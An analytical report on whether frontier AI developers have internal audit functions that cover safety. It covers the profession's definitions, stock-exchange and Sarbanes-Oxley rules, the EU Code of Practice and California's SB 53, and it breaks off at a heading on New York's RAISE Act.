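# Do frontier AI developers have internal audit that covers safety? The public evidence

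## What internal audit is and what would count as evidence that it covers safety

Internal audit is a team that checks whether a company's risk management works and reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers it checks. The discipline dates from the 1930s. It is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

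Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Their staff test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and managers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Many developers have also published a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Outsiders can only partly determine whether internal audit examines any of this, because the companies don't publish most of the documents that would show it.

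### How the profession defines it

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is the profession's international association. Its *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines internal auditing as an "independent, objective assurance and advisory service" that evaluates and improves an organisation's governance, risk management and controls. Assurance here means a statement that raises people's confidence in a process because someone has compared the process with set criteria. The internal audit function is whoever provides this service, whether one person or a large department, and its head is called the chief audit executive, though job titles vary. A company may contract out some or all of the function, so a developer with no auditor on its payroll could still have internal audit.

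The most important word in the definition is "independent". Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the chief audit executive reports directly to the board, which authorises their appointment and removal and meets with them without senior management present. "Board" can mean a committee, and in practice it is usually the audit committee, which oversees financial reporting and the external auditor. On administrative matters, the chief audit executive often reports to a manager, ideally the chief executive. The Society for Corporate Governance, an association of company secretaries and general counsel, describes this split as common in its *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026). Reporting to an executive is therefore compatible with independence, as long as the chief audit executive also reports to the board.

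Under the standards, an auditor is also presumed to lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for within the previous 12 months. At an AI developer, this would apply, for example, to a researcher who moved from the model-testing team to internal audit in spring and audited the tests in autumn.

### The three lines model

Companies that take risk seriously tend to have several teams working on it, and the three lines model is the usual way to separate their roles. The first line is the people who run the business, who own the risks they create. The second line is the specialists who advise, monitor and challenge them, and the third is internal audit.

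Suppose a developer has trained a new model. A test team runs experiments to see whether the model could help someone produce a pathogen, and reports that it falls short of the danger threshold in the company's safety framework. A risk team then challenges the result, asking whether the testers tried hard enough to draw the capability out and whether the model would do better with software tools that the experiments left out. Internal auditors would report to the board on whether the test team followed its own procedure, whether the risk team pressed its objections or just signed the form, and whether the executives who approved the release saw the doubts as well as the headline result.

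Internal auditors would not normally repeat the experiment, though a technically strong team might. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, suggests that they could examine how the company chooses which tests to run, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations of them. His reason is that the people who test a model during training are often the people who built it, and they have strong incentives to release it.

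The board needs an internal audit team because its outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. Schuett treats this as a principal-agent problem, because the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk but the executives hold the information. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that estimate.

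In its 2024 revision of the position paper on the Three Lines Model, the IIA describes the lines as roles rather than departments, and accepts that one team may hold both first-line and second-line roles. A developer's dangerous-capability testers could plausibly belong to either line. But the IIA does not allow internal audit to make management decisions and then vouch for them.

Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026*, a commentary from a seller of risk-management software, traces the Three Lines Model to British financial regulators, who noted in 2003 that many firms used "three lines of defence". The IIA popularised that version in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a new text replaced the earlier paper on July 8, 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure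 survived, and Protecht agrees. But Protecht complains that the IIA now encourages internal auditors to do many things that a mature risk team already does, such as running workshops to identify risks. The IIA's briefing for boards, *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), addresses this kind of concern by saying that auditors can be independent without being isolated. They may share information and plans with risk teams as long as management cannot steer their conclusions.

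### Checks that resemble internal audit

Much of the confusion about AI developers comes from the phrase "internal audit", which people outside corporate governance use for any audit that a company carries out on itself. In that sense, engineers who review a colleague's safety tests have done an internal audit. Schuett separates this usage from the corporate one, in which internal audit is a function outside the management hierarchy that evaluates risk management to give the board assurance. He points out that Birhane and colleagues (2024) classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the company they examine. Under that classification, even METR, an outside research organisation that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, would count as an internal auditor.

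A compliance review, which checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, is harder to distinguish from internal audit, because Schuett lists the same check among the things internal audit could do. The work may be identical, but the two differ in who does it and whom they answer to. If a policy or legal team does the review for the executives, it is second-line work. The IIA says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. A compliance officer who briefs the board directly is therefore still not doing internal audit, although the IIA considers that arrangement proper. If the chief audit executive also runs compliance, the board needs someone else to provide assurance about compliance. A developer's statement that it "reviewed compliance" with its framework is therefore little evidence of internal audit unless it also names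 the reviewer.

A third-party audit comes from an outside organisation. Schuett regards such auditors as even more independent than internal audit, so a developer without an internal team may still be checked. But Gomez and colleagues describe the outside checks that developers buy as mostly narrow: METR tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for scheming and deception, and Irregular for skill at cyberattacks, while other firms certify information security. None of these engagements includes internal audit's standing mandate to examine how the whole company manages risk. An outside firm can hold that mandate if the board hires it as the company's internal auditor, so whether an outside firm's presence is evidence of internal audit depends on what the firm was hired to do.

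### Three questions for each company

The definitions come down to three questions that one can put to any developer.

1. Does the company have an internal audit function?
2. Does that function report to the board independently of senior management?
3. Does its scope include safety, meaning processes such as dangerous-capability tests and release decisions?

The existence of an internal audit function does not show that it covers safety. The function works under a charter, a board-approved document that sets out what the auditors may examine. The IIA lets the charter cover the whole organisation or only part of it, and gives a focus on financial statements as one example of a permissible scope. A team that examines only the accounts can therefore meet the profession's standards in full.

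This matters because the outside pressure to set up internal audit is often about money. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law of 2002, makes public companies assess their controls over financial reporting, and some stock exchanges have their own rules. A developer preparing to list its shares might hire an experienced chief audit executive, give that person direct access to the audit committee, and have the new team spend two years on revenue recognition and access to the accounting software. The answers to the three questions would then be yes, yes and no, because the team would not have audited safety.

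However, modern internal audit is supposed to follow risk. Gomez and colleagues describe a method in which the chief audit executive derives the audit plan from the organisation's risk profile and the board approves it. By this logic, a company that publicly warns of catastrophic harm from its products should have safety near the top of the plan. This is a reason to expect coverage at a developer with a well-run audit function, but it is not evidence that any particular developer has it. The argument also would not apply where the charter restricts internal audit to finance.

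Coverage also comes in degrees. Gomez and colleagues sort what auditors could examine into three layers:

- **The model.** Do dangerous-capability tests reflect how the model really behaves, and do the filters that block harmful answers hold up under attack?
- **The systems around it.** Can the company protect the model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) from theft, control who uses unreleased models, notice misuse and respond to incidents?
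- **Governance.** Who can approve a release, who can stop one, and do warnings reach the board?

They judge that ordinary IT and security auditors could do much of the systems work and that governance audits need little special technical equipment, but that auditing the model itself requires specialists, who are scarce. If so, a team that began with financial controls would probably audit computer security first and capability tests last. Evidence that internal audit reviews access controls should then count as partial coverage, since it would not show whether anyone independent has ever examined a decision to release a model.

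Good evidence on scope would be a charter or audit plan that names safety processes, or a company's statement that internal audit has reviewed its safety framework. Good evidence of independence would be an audit committee charter that gives the committee power over the chief audit executive's appointment and provides for private meetings between them. Titles are poor evidence either that a company has internal audit or that it lacks it. The Society for Corporate Governance says that companies combine and distribute these roles in many ways, and asks that nobody use the three lines model as a checklist. The Society has an interest in this position because its members would be the ones marked down, but the caution is fair. The board needs to hear findings that management could not alter, and a company might arrange this without calling it internal audit.

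### How the question arose

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, raised the question in 2023, in an article that the journal *Risk Analysis* published in 2024. He mainly argued that developers should have internal audit, but he also observed that they "do not seem to" have set it up, appointed a chief risk officer or formed a board committee for risk. He found no sign of any other team responsible for evaluating whether their risk management worked.

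In a footnote, Schuett notes that the claim rests on public information and acknowledges that developers may have kept some structures private or may use different terms for them. The claim is no longer accurate when people repeat it without this qualification, as "AI companies have no internal audit." It also treats developers as a group, although Google DeepMind belongs to a large listed company and Anthropic was a young private one in 2023.

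In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues, most of them at the London organisation Arcadia Impact, examined how a developer could build such a function. In their introduction, they say they see "little evidence" that internal or external assurance extends to company-wide governance, organisational controls or compliance with safety frameworks. This claim is broader than Schuett's observation because it includes outside auditors, but it leaves open whether a given company has an internal audit team. They cite earlier work by Homewood and colleagues for the claim rather than presenting a new count.

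Neither finding amounts to an accusation of rule-breaking. The IIA itself acknowledges that internal audit "is not required for all organizations".

### What silence proves

Both papers rely on what companies have not disclosed. The more likely a company would be to mention internal audit if it had it, the more its silence suggests that it doesn't.

Suppose that 100 of 200 companies have an internal audit function, that 90% of those 100 say so publicly, and that no company falsely claims to have one. The silent companies are then the 10 that have the function but don't mention it and the 100 that lack it. Since only 10 of these 110 companies have internal audit, a company's silence lowers the probability that it has the function from 50% to about 9%.

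If only 30% of the companies with internal audit would disclose it, 70 of those 100 companies would say nothing, as would the 100 without it. The probability that a silent company has internal audit would then be 70 in 170, or about 41%, only slightly below the initial 50%. Silence is therefore much weaker evidence than in the first case, where it comes close to settling the question.

If *p* is the initial probability that a company has the function, and *d* is the chance that a company with the function would disclose it, then the probability after the company discloses nothing is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]. For example, if *p* is 80%, as might suit a large listed company, and *d* is 30%, the probability is still about 74%.

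None of these figures is an estimate for a real developer, and nobody has measured *d*, which must differ greatly between documents. A company that describes its audit committee to investors has an obvious place to mention internal audit, so an omission there is more informative than one in a blog post about a new model. If the same habit of saying little about corporate structure explains why ten blog posts lack the words "internal audit", they are not ten independent pieces of evidence, and their probabilities cannot simply be multiplied.

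Silence about scope is even weaker evidence. A company might tell investors that it has internal auditors but never publish what they plan to examine. If only one in ten companies whose auditors cover safety would mention it, silence lowers the probability of safety coverage from 50% to about 47%. But when a safety framework lists everyone who checks compliance with it, the absence of internal auditors from the list is much stronger evidence, because a company whose internal auditors did the checking would have every reason to name them.

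## Why a private AI company need not have internal audit, and what a stock listing changes

Leaving AI-specific law aside, a private AI company in the United States is not required to have internal audit. State company law, federal securities law and stock exchange rules do not impose this duty on private AI developers, and neither does any law written for a single industry. Banks, by contrast, have supervisors who expect internal audit.

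### What company law asks of a board

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's corporation statute doesn't mention internal audit. The state's courts have added a duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board's attention. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because the complaint plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the company's central risk.

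By analogy, the board of an AI developer probably needs some channel for reports about dangerous models. But internal audit is only one such channel, and a regular report from the head of safety might well satisfy a court.

Federal securities law does not generally require internal audit either, even for companies whose shares trade publicly. In 2015 the IIA asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to require it at every publicly traded company, according to the institute's *Letter of Congratulations to Gary Gensler*, who became SEC chair in 2021. The institute would have had no reason to ask if the requirement had already existed. An investor or lender could still demand internal audit as a condition of a deal, but outsiders would rarely see the contract.

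### The New York Stock Exchange requires it

Section 303A.07(c) of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) Listed Company Manual requires each listed company to have an internal audit function. *IPOs* (Dunshee, 2026), a post on a blog for corporate lawyers, explains that the function's purpose is to give management and the audit committee "ongoing assessments" of the company's risk management processes and internal controls. The company may hire an outside firm to do the work, but not the firm that audits its accounts.

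The Manual also covers internal audit's independence, though less strictly than the IIA's standards. It does not require the board to appoint the chief audit executive, but the audit committee's charter must provide for oversight of the internal audit function's performance and for separate meetings with the internal auditors. An NYSE company must post this charter on its website, so outsiders can partly assess internal audit's independence without asking the company.

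The rule's phrase "risk management processes" could easily include dangerous-capability tests at a company whose main risks come from its models. But the rule doesn't require auditors to examine any particular subject, so a company could probably satisfy it with audits of accounting, computer security and legal compliance alone.

The NYSE's internal audit rule applies even to companies that their founders control. NYSE (2026) treats a company as "controlled" if one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors, and relaxes some governance rules for it. The version the SEC published in 2004 limits this relief to sections 303A.01, .04 and .05, which cover independent directors and the committees on nominations and pay. A controlled company must comply with the other sections, including the one on internal audit. Mark Zuckerberg has this kind of control at Meta, but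 Meta trades on Nasdaq, which has no internal audit rule.

### Nasdaq proposed the same rule and dropped it

On February 20, 2013, Nasdaq asked the SEC to approve a new Rule 5645, under which each listed company "must establish and maintain" an internal audit function. The SEC (2013) published the text for comment. Goodwin's *Nasdaq Proposes Rule Requiring Internal Audit Function at All Listed Companies* (2013), a law firm's note to clients, gives the deadline as December 31, 2013, and calls the proposal substantially similar to the rule the NYSE adopted in 2003.

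Listed companies objected. According to WilmerHale's *NASDAQ Withdraws Internal Audit Proposal*, many comments raised concerns about the rule's impact, particularly on smaller companies. Nasdaq told its companies that it was withdrawing the proposal because of "the breadth and nature of the comments" and intended to revise and resubmit it. The SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Change* (2013) followed on June 18.

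Thirteen years later, Cooley's *NYSE Proposes Extending Internal Audit Transition Period*, written in the late summer of 2026, says that Nasdaq still does not require an internal audit function, "although many of the larger companies do" have one.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia all trade on Nasdaq, so their listings do not require them to have internal audit. Worries about small companies helped to defeat a rule that would have required it, though Alphabet or Microsoft could have complied at trivial cost. Alphabet's listing therefore doesn't show that Google DeepMind has internal audit. Alphabet's statements to investors about its audit team are much better evidence.

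### The NYSE may give new companies five years

A company does not need internal audit on its first day of trading on the NYSE. In August 2013, the SEC (2013) approved a one-year transition period for companies that list through an initial public offering (IPO), a carve-out or a spin-off. Davis Polk's *NYSE IPO Companies Gain a Transition Period to Meet Internal Audit Requirements* (2013) explains that companies moving from another exchange already had the same period.

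On July 31, 2026, the NYSE asked the SEC to let it extend the period from one year to five. According to Dunshee, the exchange argues that new public companies are already upgrading their accounting systems and hiring staff, and that new directors need time to learn the business before they can help design a useful audit function. The exchange also argues that other rules protect investors in the meantime, and that Nasdaq companies manage without such a requirement.

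Some of the NYSE's reasoning is weaker than it looks. One of the other protections it cites is the external auditor's annual report to the audit committee on "internal quality control procedures". Under the Manual, those are the audit firm's own procedures, so the report contains little about how the listed company manages risk. The NYSE also argues that its internal audit rule came before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and therefore supplements it. But Congress passed the Act in 2002, and the rule dates from 2003, although companies began reporting on their controls under the Act only in 2004.

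The practical argument is much stronger for a young company with a small finance department than for an AI developer with billions of dollars in revenue, but nothing in Dunshee's account suggests that the proposal distinguishes between them.

The comparison with Nasdaq is an argument about competition. CFO Brew's *NYSE proposal to push back internal audit timeline draws auditor opposition* reports the NYSE's point that companies could list on Nasdaq instead. An AI developer that regarded internal audit as a nuisance could avoid the requirement that way today.

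The IIA wants the SEC to reject the proposal (Cohn, 2026, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*). Stavely (2026), in *NYSE Wants to Give New Public Companies Five Years*, objects that a company could trade for five years and "never once have an internal auditor examine its risks". The rule would permit this. Both critics have a stake in the proposal, since the IIA represents internal auditors and Stavely works for a consultancy. Stavely also says that new companies have had a one-year period since 2003, but it dates from 2013.

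The SEC has not yet decided on the NYSE's proposal. Goodwin's *NYSE Seeks to Extend Internal Audit Transition Period to Five Years* (2026) says the SEC has 45 days from publication in the Federal Register to act, or up to 90 if it extends the period. The proposal was published on August 18, and comments were due by September 8. The IIA's *Request for Extension of the Comment Period* (2026) asked the SEC to extend that deadline. The 90 days ran out on November 16. That day, the IIA (2026) issued a response to the SEC's decision to review the proposal. Under the Securities Exchange Act, a formal review gives the SEC 180 days from publication, which it may extend by up to 60 days, so a decision could come as late as April 2027. As of early December 2026, the one-year transition period still appears to apply.

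### Sarbanes-Oxley is about the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies to companies listed on either exchange, because it covers companies that file regular reports with the SEC. It normally doesn't cover a private developer, but it would cover one that sold registered bonds to the public, even without listing any shares.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify, with every quarterly and annual report, that to their knowledge the report contains no material misstatement and the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. They also certify that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls, the procedures that bring information to the people who decide what to tell investors. They must tell the external auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls over financial reporting, and about any fraud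 by people with a significant role in those controls.

Section 404(a) requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year and publish its conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the external auditor to examine the same controls and give its own opinion, called an attestation. Smaller companies are exempt from the attestation, as are "emerging growth companies", a category for new companies with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion. A frontier developer with several billion dollars in revenue would be too large for that category.

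A newly public company doesn't have to comply with section 404 until its second annual report, which must include management's assessment and, if the company is large enough to need one, the attestation. Its executives must sign certificates starting with the first periodic report, but they can leave out some of the wording about financial controls until management has made its first assessment.

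None of this mentions an internal audit team, but companies build one anyway because of the work involved in checking financial controls. For example, a developer that charges customers for each token, a fragment of text that its model reads or writes, reports the correct revenue only if its systems count the tokens properly, apply the right price and bill the right customer. Someone has to document the control at each step, test it on a sample of transactions and record any failures, such as an engineer being able to change the token counts without anyone's approval. The company then has to do the same for payroll, share awards and contracts for computing power.

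Executives who must sign the results have good reason to want testers who don't run the processes they test. Internal audit can also reduce the external audit fee, because auditing standards let the external auditor rely on some of the work of competent and objective internal auditors. In a March 2026 statement calling for changes to the Act, the IIA describes internal audit as critical to compliance and complains that the law does not "formally define or recognize" it.

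A company can also give this testing to a compliance team under the chief financial officer, which would make it second-line work. A job advertisement for a "SOX manager" at an AI developer is therefore weak evidence that the developer has internal audit, and no evidence that anyone audits safety.

Section 404 concerns whether the financial statements are reliable. If a developer released a model that helped someone make a pathogen, its internal control over financial reporting could still be effective, as long as the accounts were right. A federal judge drew a similar line in 2024, holding that the phrase "internal accounting controls" in an older securities law does not cover cybersecurity. The SEC had brought that case in 2023 against the software company SolarWinds over its security before a large hack. Tests of whether a model can help with bioweapons are presumably even further from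 accounting than cybersecurity is.

Section 302 is a little more relevant to safety, because disclosure controls cover more than the accounts. In 2021 the SEC penalised First American, a title insurer, after its executives made public statements about a security flaw without knowing that the company's security staff had found it months earlier. An AI developer could face a similar penalty if it told investors that it tests every model before release and its executives never learned that staff had skipped a test. But the company's duty is to get information to the people who write its disclosures. It doesn't have to check whether the tests were good, and it can comply without internal auditors.

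Even the financial checks may apply to fewer companies. On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed to simplify the categories that decide which companies need an attestation. The Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* cites the SEC's estimate that about 60% of the companies now subject to 404(b) would become exempt. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, gives a figure of about 81%, but it covers all domestic companies in the SEC's analysis that would need no attestation by default, including those already exempt. The proposal would raise the size threshold, but frontier developers are far too large to benefit from that.

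AI developers that go public could benefit from a different part of the SEC's proposal. Only "large accelerated filers" would still need an attestation, and according to the Center for Audit Quality, a newly public company could not enter that category for five years, whatever its size. The Center represents audit firms, and Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reports that accounting firms could lose more than $400 million in fees. The SEC had not approved the plan when Umesh wrote in late September. CFO Brew says the proposal fits awkwardly with the NYSE's case, which relies on section 404 as a safeguard while the SEC is proposing to cut it back.

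### What changes for a developer that lists

Suppose a private developer with several billion dollars in revenue lists its shares on March 1, 2027, and its financial year ends each December 31. Under the rules in force in early December 2026, it would have the following duties.

| | Stays private | Lists on Nasdaq | Lists on the NYSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal audit function | No duty | No duty | By March 1, 2028 |
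| Executives' certificates (section 302) | No duty | From the first quarterly report, in spring 2027 | The same |
| Management's assessment of financial controls (404(a)) | No duty | In the annual report for 2028, due in early 2029 | The same |
| External auditor's attestation (404(b)) | No duty | In the annual report for 2028 | The same |
| Internal audit of AI safety | No duty | No duty | Not named in the rule |

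The developer would also need an audit committee on either exchange. Securities Lawyer 101's *Securities Law, NYSE, NASDAQ & OTC Markets Listings & Compliance* describes a phase-in that requires at least one independent member at listing, an independent majority within 90 days, and a fully independent committee within a year. On the NYSE, the committee's charter would have to cover the design and implementation of the internal audit function until the function existed, while a Nasdaq company's committee might never discuss internal audit.

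A developer listed on the NYSE would need an internal audit team by March 2028, and its management would have to make its first assessment of the financial controls at the end of that year. The team would therefore probably audit the accounts before it audited safety. A developer listed on Nasdaq would face the same deadline for assessing its financial controls and would probably hire some of the same kinds of staff, perhaps well before listing, but it could organise them as it liked.

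If the SEC approved both proposals in time, the developer could list on the NYSE in 2027 and trade until 2032 without an internal audit function or an external opinion on its financial controls. Its executives would still have to sign their certificates, and management would still have to assess the controls.

If a listed company doesn't mention internal audit, what outsiders can infer depends on its exchange. An NYSE company almost certainly has internal audit once the transition period has passed, because the Manual requires it. A large Nasdaq company probably has it too, but only because large companies usually do.

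### Hong Kong asks for internal audit or an explanation

Under the Corporate Governance Code of Hong Kong's stock exchange, a listed company should have an internal audit function. This part of the code applies on a "comply or explain" basis. A company without the function should review each year whether it needs one and explain the absence in its corporate governance report.

Two Chinese developers of frontier models, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They are much smaller than Alphabet or Microsoft, but the Hong Kong exchange requires more of them on internal audit than Nasdaq requires of the two American companies. Z.ai or MiniMax could lawfully go without internal audit, but it would have to say so and explain why. Their annual reports are therefore an unusually good source of evidence on whether they have it.

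Hong Kong's code may also matter for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and is listed in both New York and Hong Kong. The NYSE lets foreign companies follow their home country's practice instead of most of its governance rules, including the one on internal audit, so the softer Hong Kong provision could be the one that applies to Alibaba.

The code describes internal audit in general terms, as an independent appraisal of whether the company's risk management and internal controls are adequate and effective. As in New York, this wording allows internal audit to cover AI safety but doesn't require it.

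## Whether AI laws and codes require internal audit of safety

The main laws written for frontier AI developers do not require internal audit. The European Union's code of practice comes closest, because companies that sign it must have someone give their boards assurance about safety. California and New York require developers to describe their internal governance but let them design it.

### The EU Code requires assurance, not an audit team

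The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. Under Article 55, they must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The article doesn't mention internal audit.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. Its safety chapter, which is far more detailed than the Act, requires each signatory to adopt a safety framework that describes, among other things, who is responsible for managing systemic risk (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

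Commitment 8 governs how a signatory divides that responsibility. Its Measure 8.1 closely follows the three lines model. Executives who run research and products own the risks, a risk officer supports and monitors their work, someone else provides assurance, and a board committee oversees all of this.

The assurance duty in the *Safety & Security Chapter* is to provide "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance" that the company's systemic-risk processes are adequate, according to the web edition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The assurance must go to "the management body in its supervisory function", meaning the board in its role overseeing executives, or to another suitable independent body. The words "as appropriate" seem to qualify only the external part, so a signatory probably can't rely on outside evaluators alone.

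Internal audit itself is optional. Measure 8.1 lists the levels of the company that should share the responsibilities, and includes internal assurance providers, such as an internal audit function, only "if available". It then describes an arrangement that is presumed to comply unless there is reason to think otherwise. In that arrangement, a party such as "a Chief Audit Executive, a Head of Internal Audit, or a relevant sub-committee" is responsible for providing assurance, with support from "an internal audit function, or equivalent". A company that wants the benefit of this presumption therefore needs an internal audit function or an equivalent, but not necessarily a chief audit executive. The measure doesn't define "equivalent".

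Summaries of the Code tend to omit these qualifications. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a table comparing companies' frameworks with the Code, describes the measure as a duty to designate an assurance role whose holder "is supported by internal audit". This description leaves out the presumption, the sub-committee and the words "or equivalent". Gomez and colleagues more accurately describe a duty to allocate responsibility for assurance.

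To benefit from the Code's presumption, a large signatory must have a risk officer who does not also run research or product development, but Measure 8.1 has no such rule for the party that provides assurance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could still object if a head of research vouched for the research division's own safety tests, because the measure requires the internal assurance activities to be "appropriate".

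However, the Code goes further than the stock exchanges' rules on scope, because it requires someone to examine safety, but it doesn't specify who. If a signatory met Measure 8.1 with a true internal audit team, that team would have to cover safety.

The Commission seems to accept that the wording needs explaining. On October 28, 2026, it published DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret Commitment 8. It focuses on Measure 8.1 "because the need for clarification is greatest here" and includes a detailed checklist for companies. The checklist consists of recommendations, so it doesn't change the measure, but the AI Office might well use it to judge what counts as adequate.

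### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. That chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, so it probably matters little for most of the smaller signatories.

Meta refused to sign the EU Commission's AI Code, complaining that it restricts innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. PPC Land reports that Meta also cited legal uncertainties. The Commission's list of signatories contains no Chinese developers, so Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax are absent too.

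Meta still has to comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't follow the Code must show compliance by other means, such as a "gap analysis" that compares its own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information. Meta might have to explain to the AI Office how it gets assurance about safety, even though it never promised to follow Measure 8.1. Its refusal to sign the Code isn't evidence that it lacks internal audit.

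Signing the Code also has limited legal effect. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and the Commission says it would not necessarily treat incomplete adherence soon after signing as a breach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that a company may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but that the Act's presumption of conformity applies only to official harmonised standards. A company could therefore follow Measure 8.1 fully and still break the Act, or comply with the Act without following the measure. The Code still matters in practice, because the Commission intends to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to it.

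### What the AI Office sees and the public doesn't

Most of the evidence that would show how a signatory meets the assurance duty goes to the AI Office or stays inside the company.

| Document | AI Office | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework, including who holds each responsibility | Full text within five business days of approval | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
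| Report on each model, including how the company decided to release it | Full text, normally by the day of release, except where national security law requires redactions | A summary on the same condition, with high-level results |
| Assessment of whether the company followed its framework, at least every 12 months | Can demand it | No duty to publish |
| Records of processes and key decisions | On request | No duty to publish |

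Companies may remove commercially sensitive material from the public summaries. The Code doesn't require a framework's summary to say who provides assurance, so a signatory could name its chief audit executive to the AI Office and leave that person out of the summary on its website. EU confidentiality rules protect what the Office receives.

The assessment in the third row is a compliance review, which must record any departures from the company's framework and the reasons for them. But the Code doesn't specify who should carry it out, so a large signatory could give the work to its lawyers and arrange assurance separately.

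Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations of models and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026). She argues that access alone isn't enough, because companies don't have to disclose judgement calls, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. Internal auditors would examine such decisions if their remit included safety. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Officials may therefore already know which signatories use internal audit for safety, even if the public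 doesn't.

### What signatories say about the assurance duty

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on May 28, 2026, does not settle whether the company has internal audit that covers safety. The document is both the public summary of OpenAI's EU framework and its framework under California law. Its section on responsibility for risk refers to "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" that check whether risk management functions follow the framework. It also says that the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU, oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

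The document doesn't name an internal audit function or any other person or team that gives the board assurance. Legal and compliance reviews are second-line work unless the reviewers are independent of management, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they are or who receives their findings. Because the Irish subsidiary's board provides oversight, a report to its directors might satisfy the Code without reaching the parent company's directors. However, OpenAI says it will also present material changes to the framework to the OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee.

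Such a section is an obvious place to mention internal auditors, so the omission is some evidence, but not much, because the section is under a page long and leaves out other roles too. It doesn't say which executive owns systemic risk or which one monitors it, and it refers readers to an older framework for more detail. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), a later statement on how it meets EU rules, covers model testing, outside experts and watermarks but not assurance.

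Microsoft's framework mentions internal audit, but Microsoft published it in February 2025, before the Code existed, so it wasn't written to explain how the company meets Measure 8.1. No signatory appears to have publicly disclosed who holds the assurance role under the Code and what that party has examined.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

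The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. One is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", which is the closest the law comes to requiring internal audit. The law doesn't mention a board committee, a chief audit executive or independence from management. A developer could write that its general counsel checks every quarter whether staff have followed the framework, and that would be an internal governance practice.

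Another of the ten subjects is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. Here too, the law requires developers to describe their approach but does not require an outside audit. OpenAI's framework, for instance, says that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also report to what extent third-party evaluators were involved.

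In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits by outside firms, including an assessment of the developer's internal controls, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures".

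The law does create one channel to the board by requiring large developers to let employees report certain dangers anonymously and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. But these reports don't give the board assurance, because nobody has to check the processes that employees don't complain about.

A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The same maximum applies to false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

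Because of these penalties, a developer that writes in its framework that internal audit reviews every release decision risks a fine if it doesn't do so. A lawyer would probably advise it to promise less, even if the auditors already did the work. The law therefore makes silence about internal audit in a Californian framework weaker evidence that auditors don't cover safety. It also makes a specific statement that they do cover it more credible.

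### New York's RAISE Act

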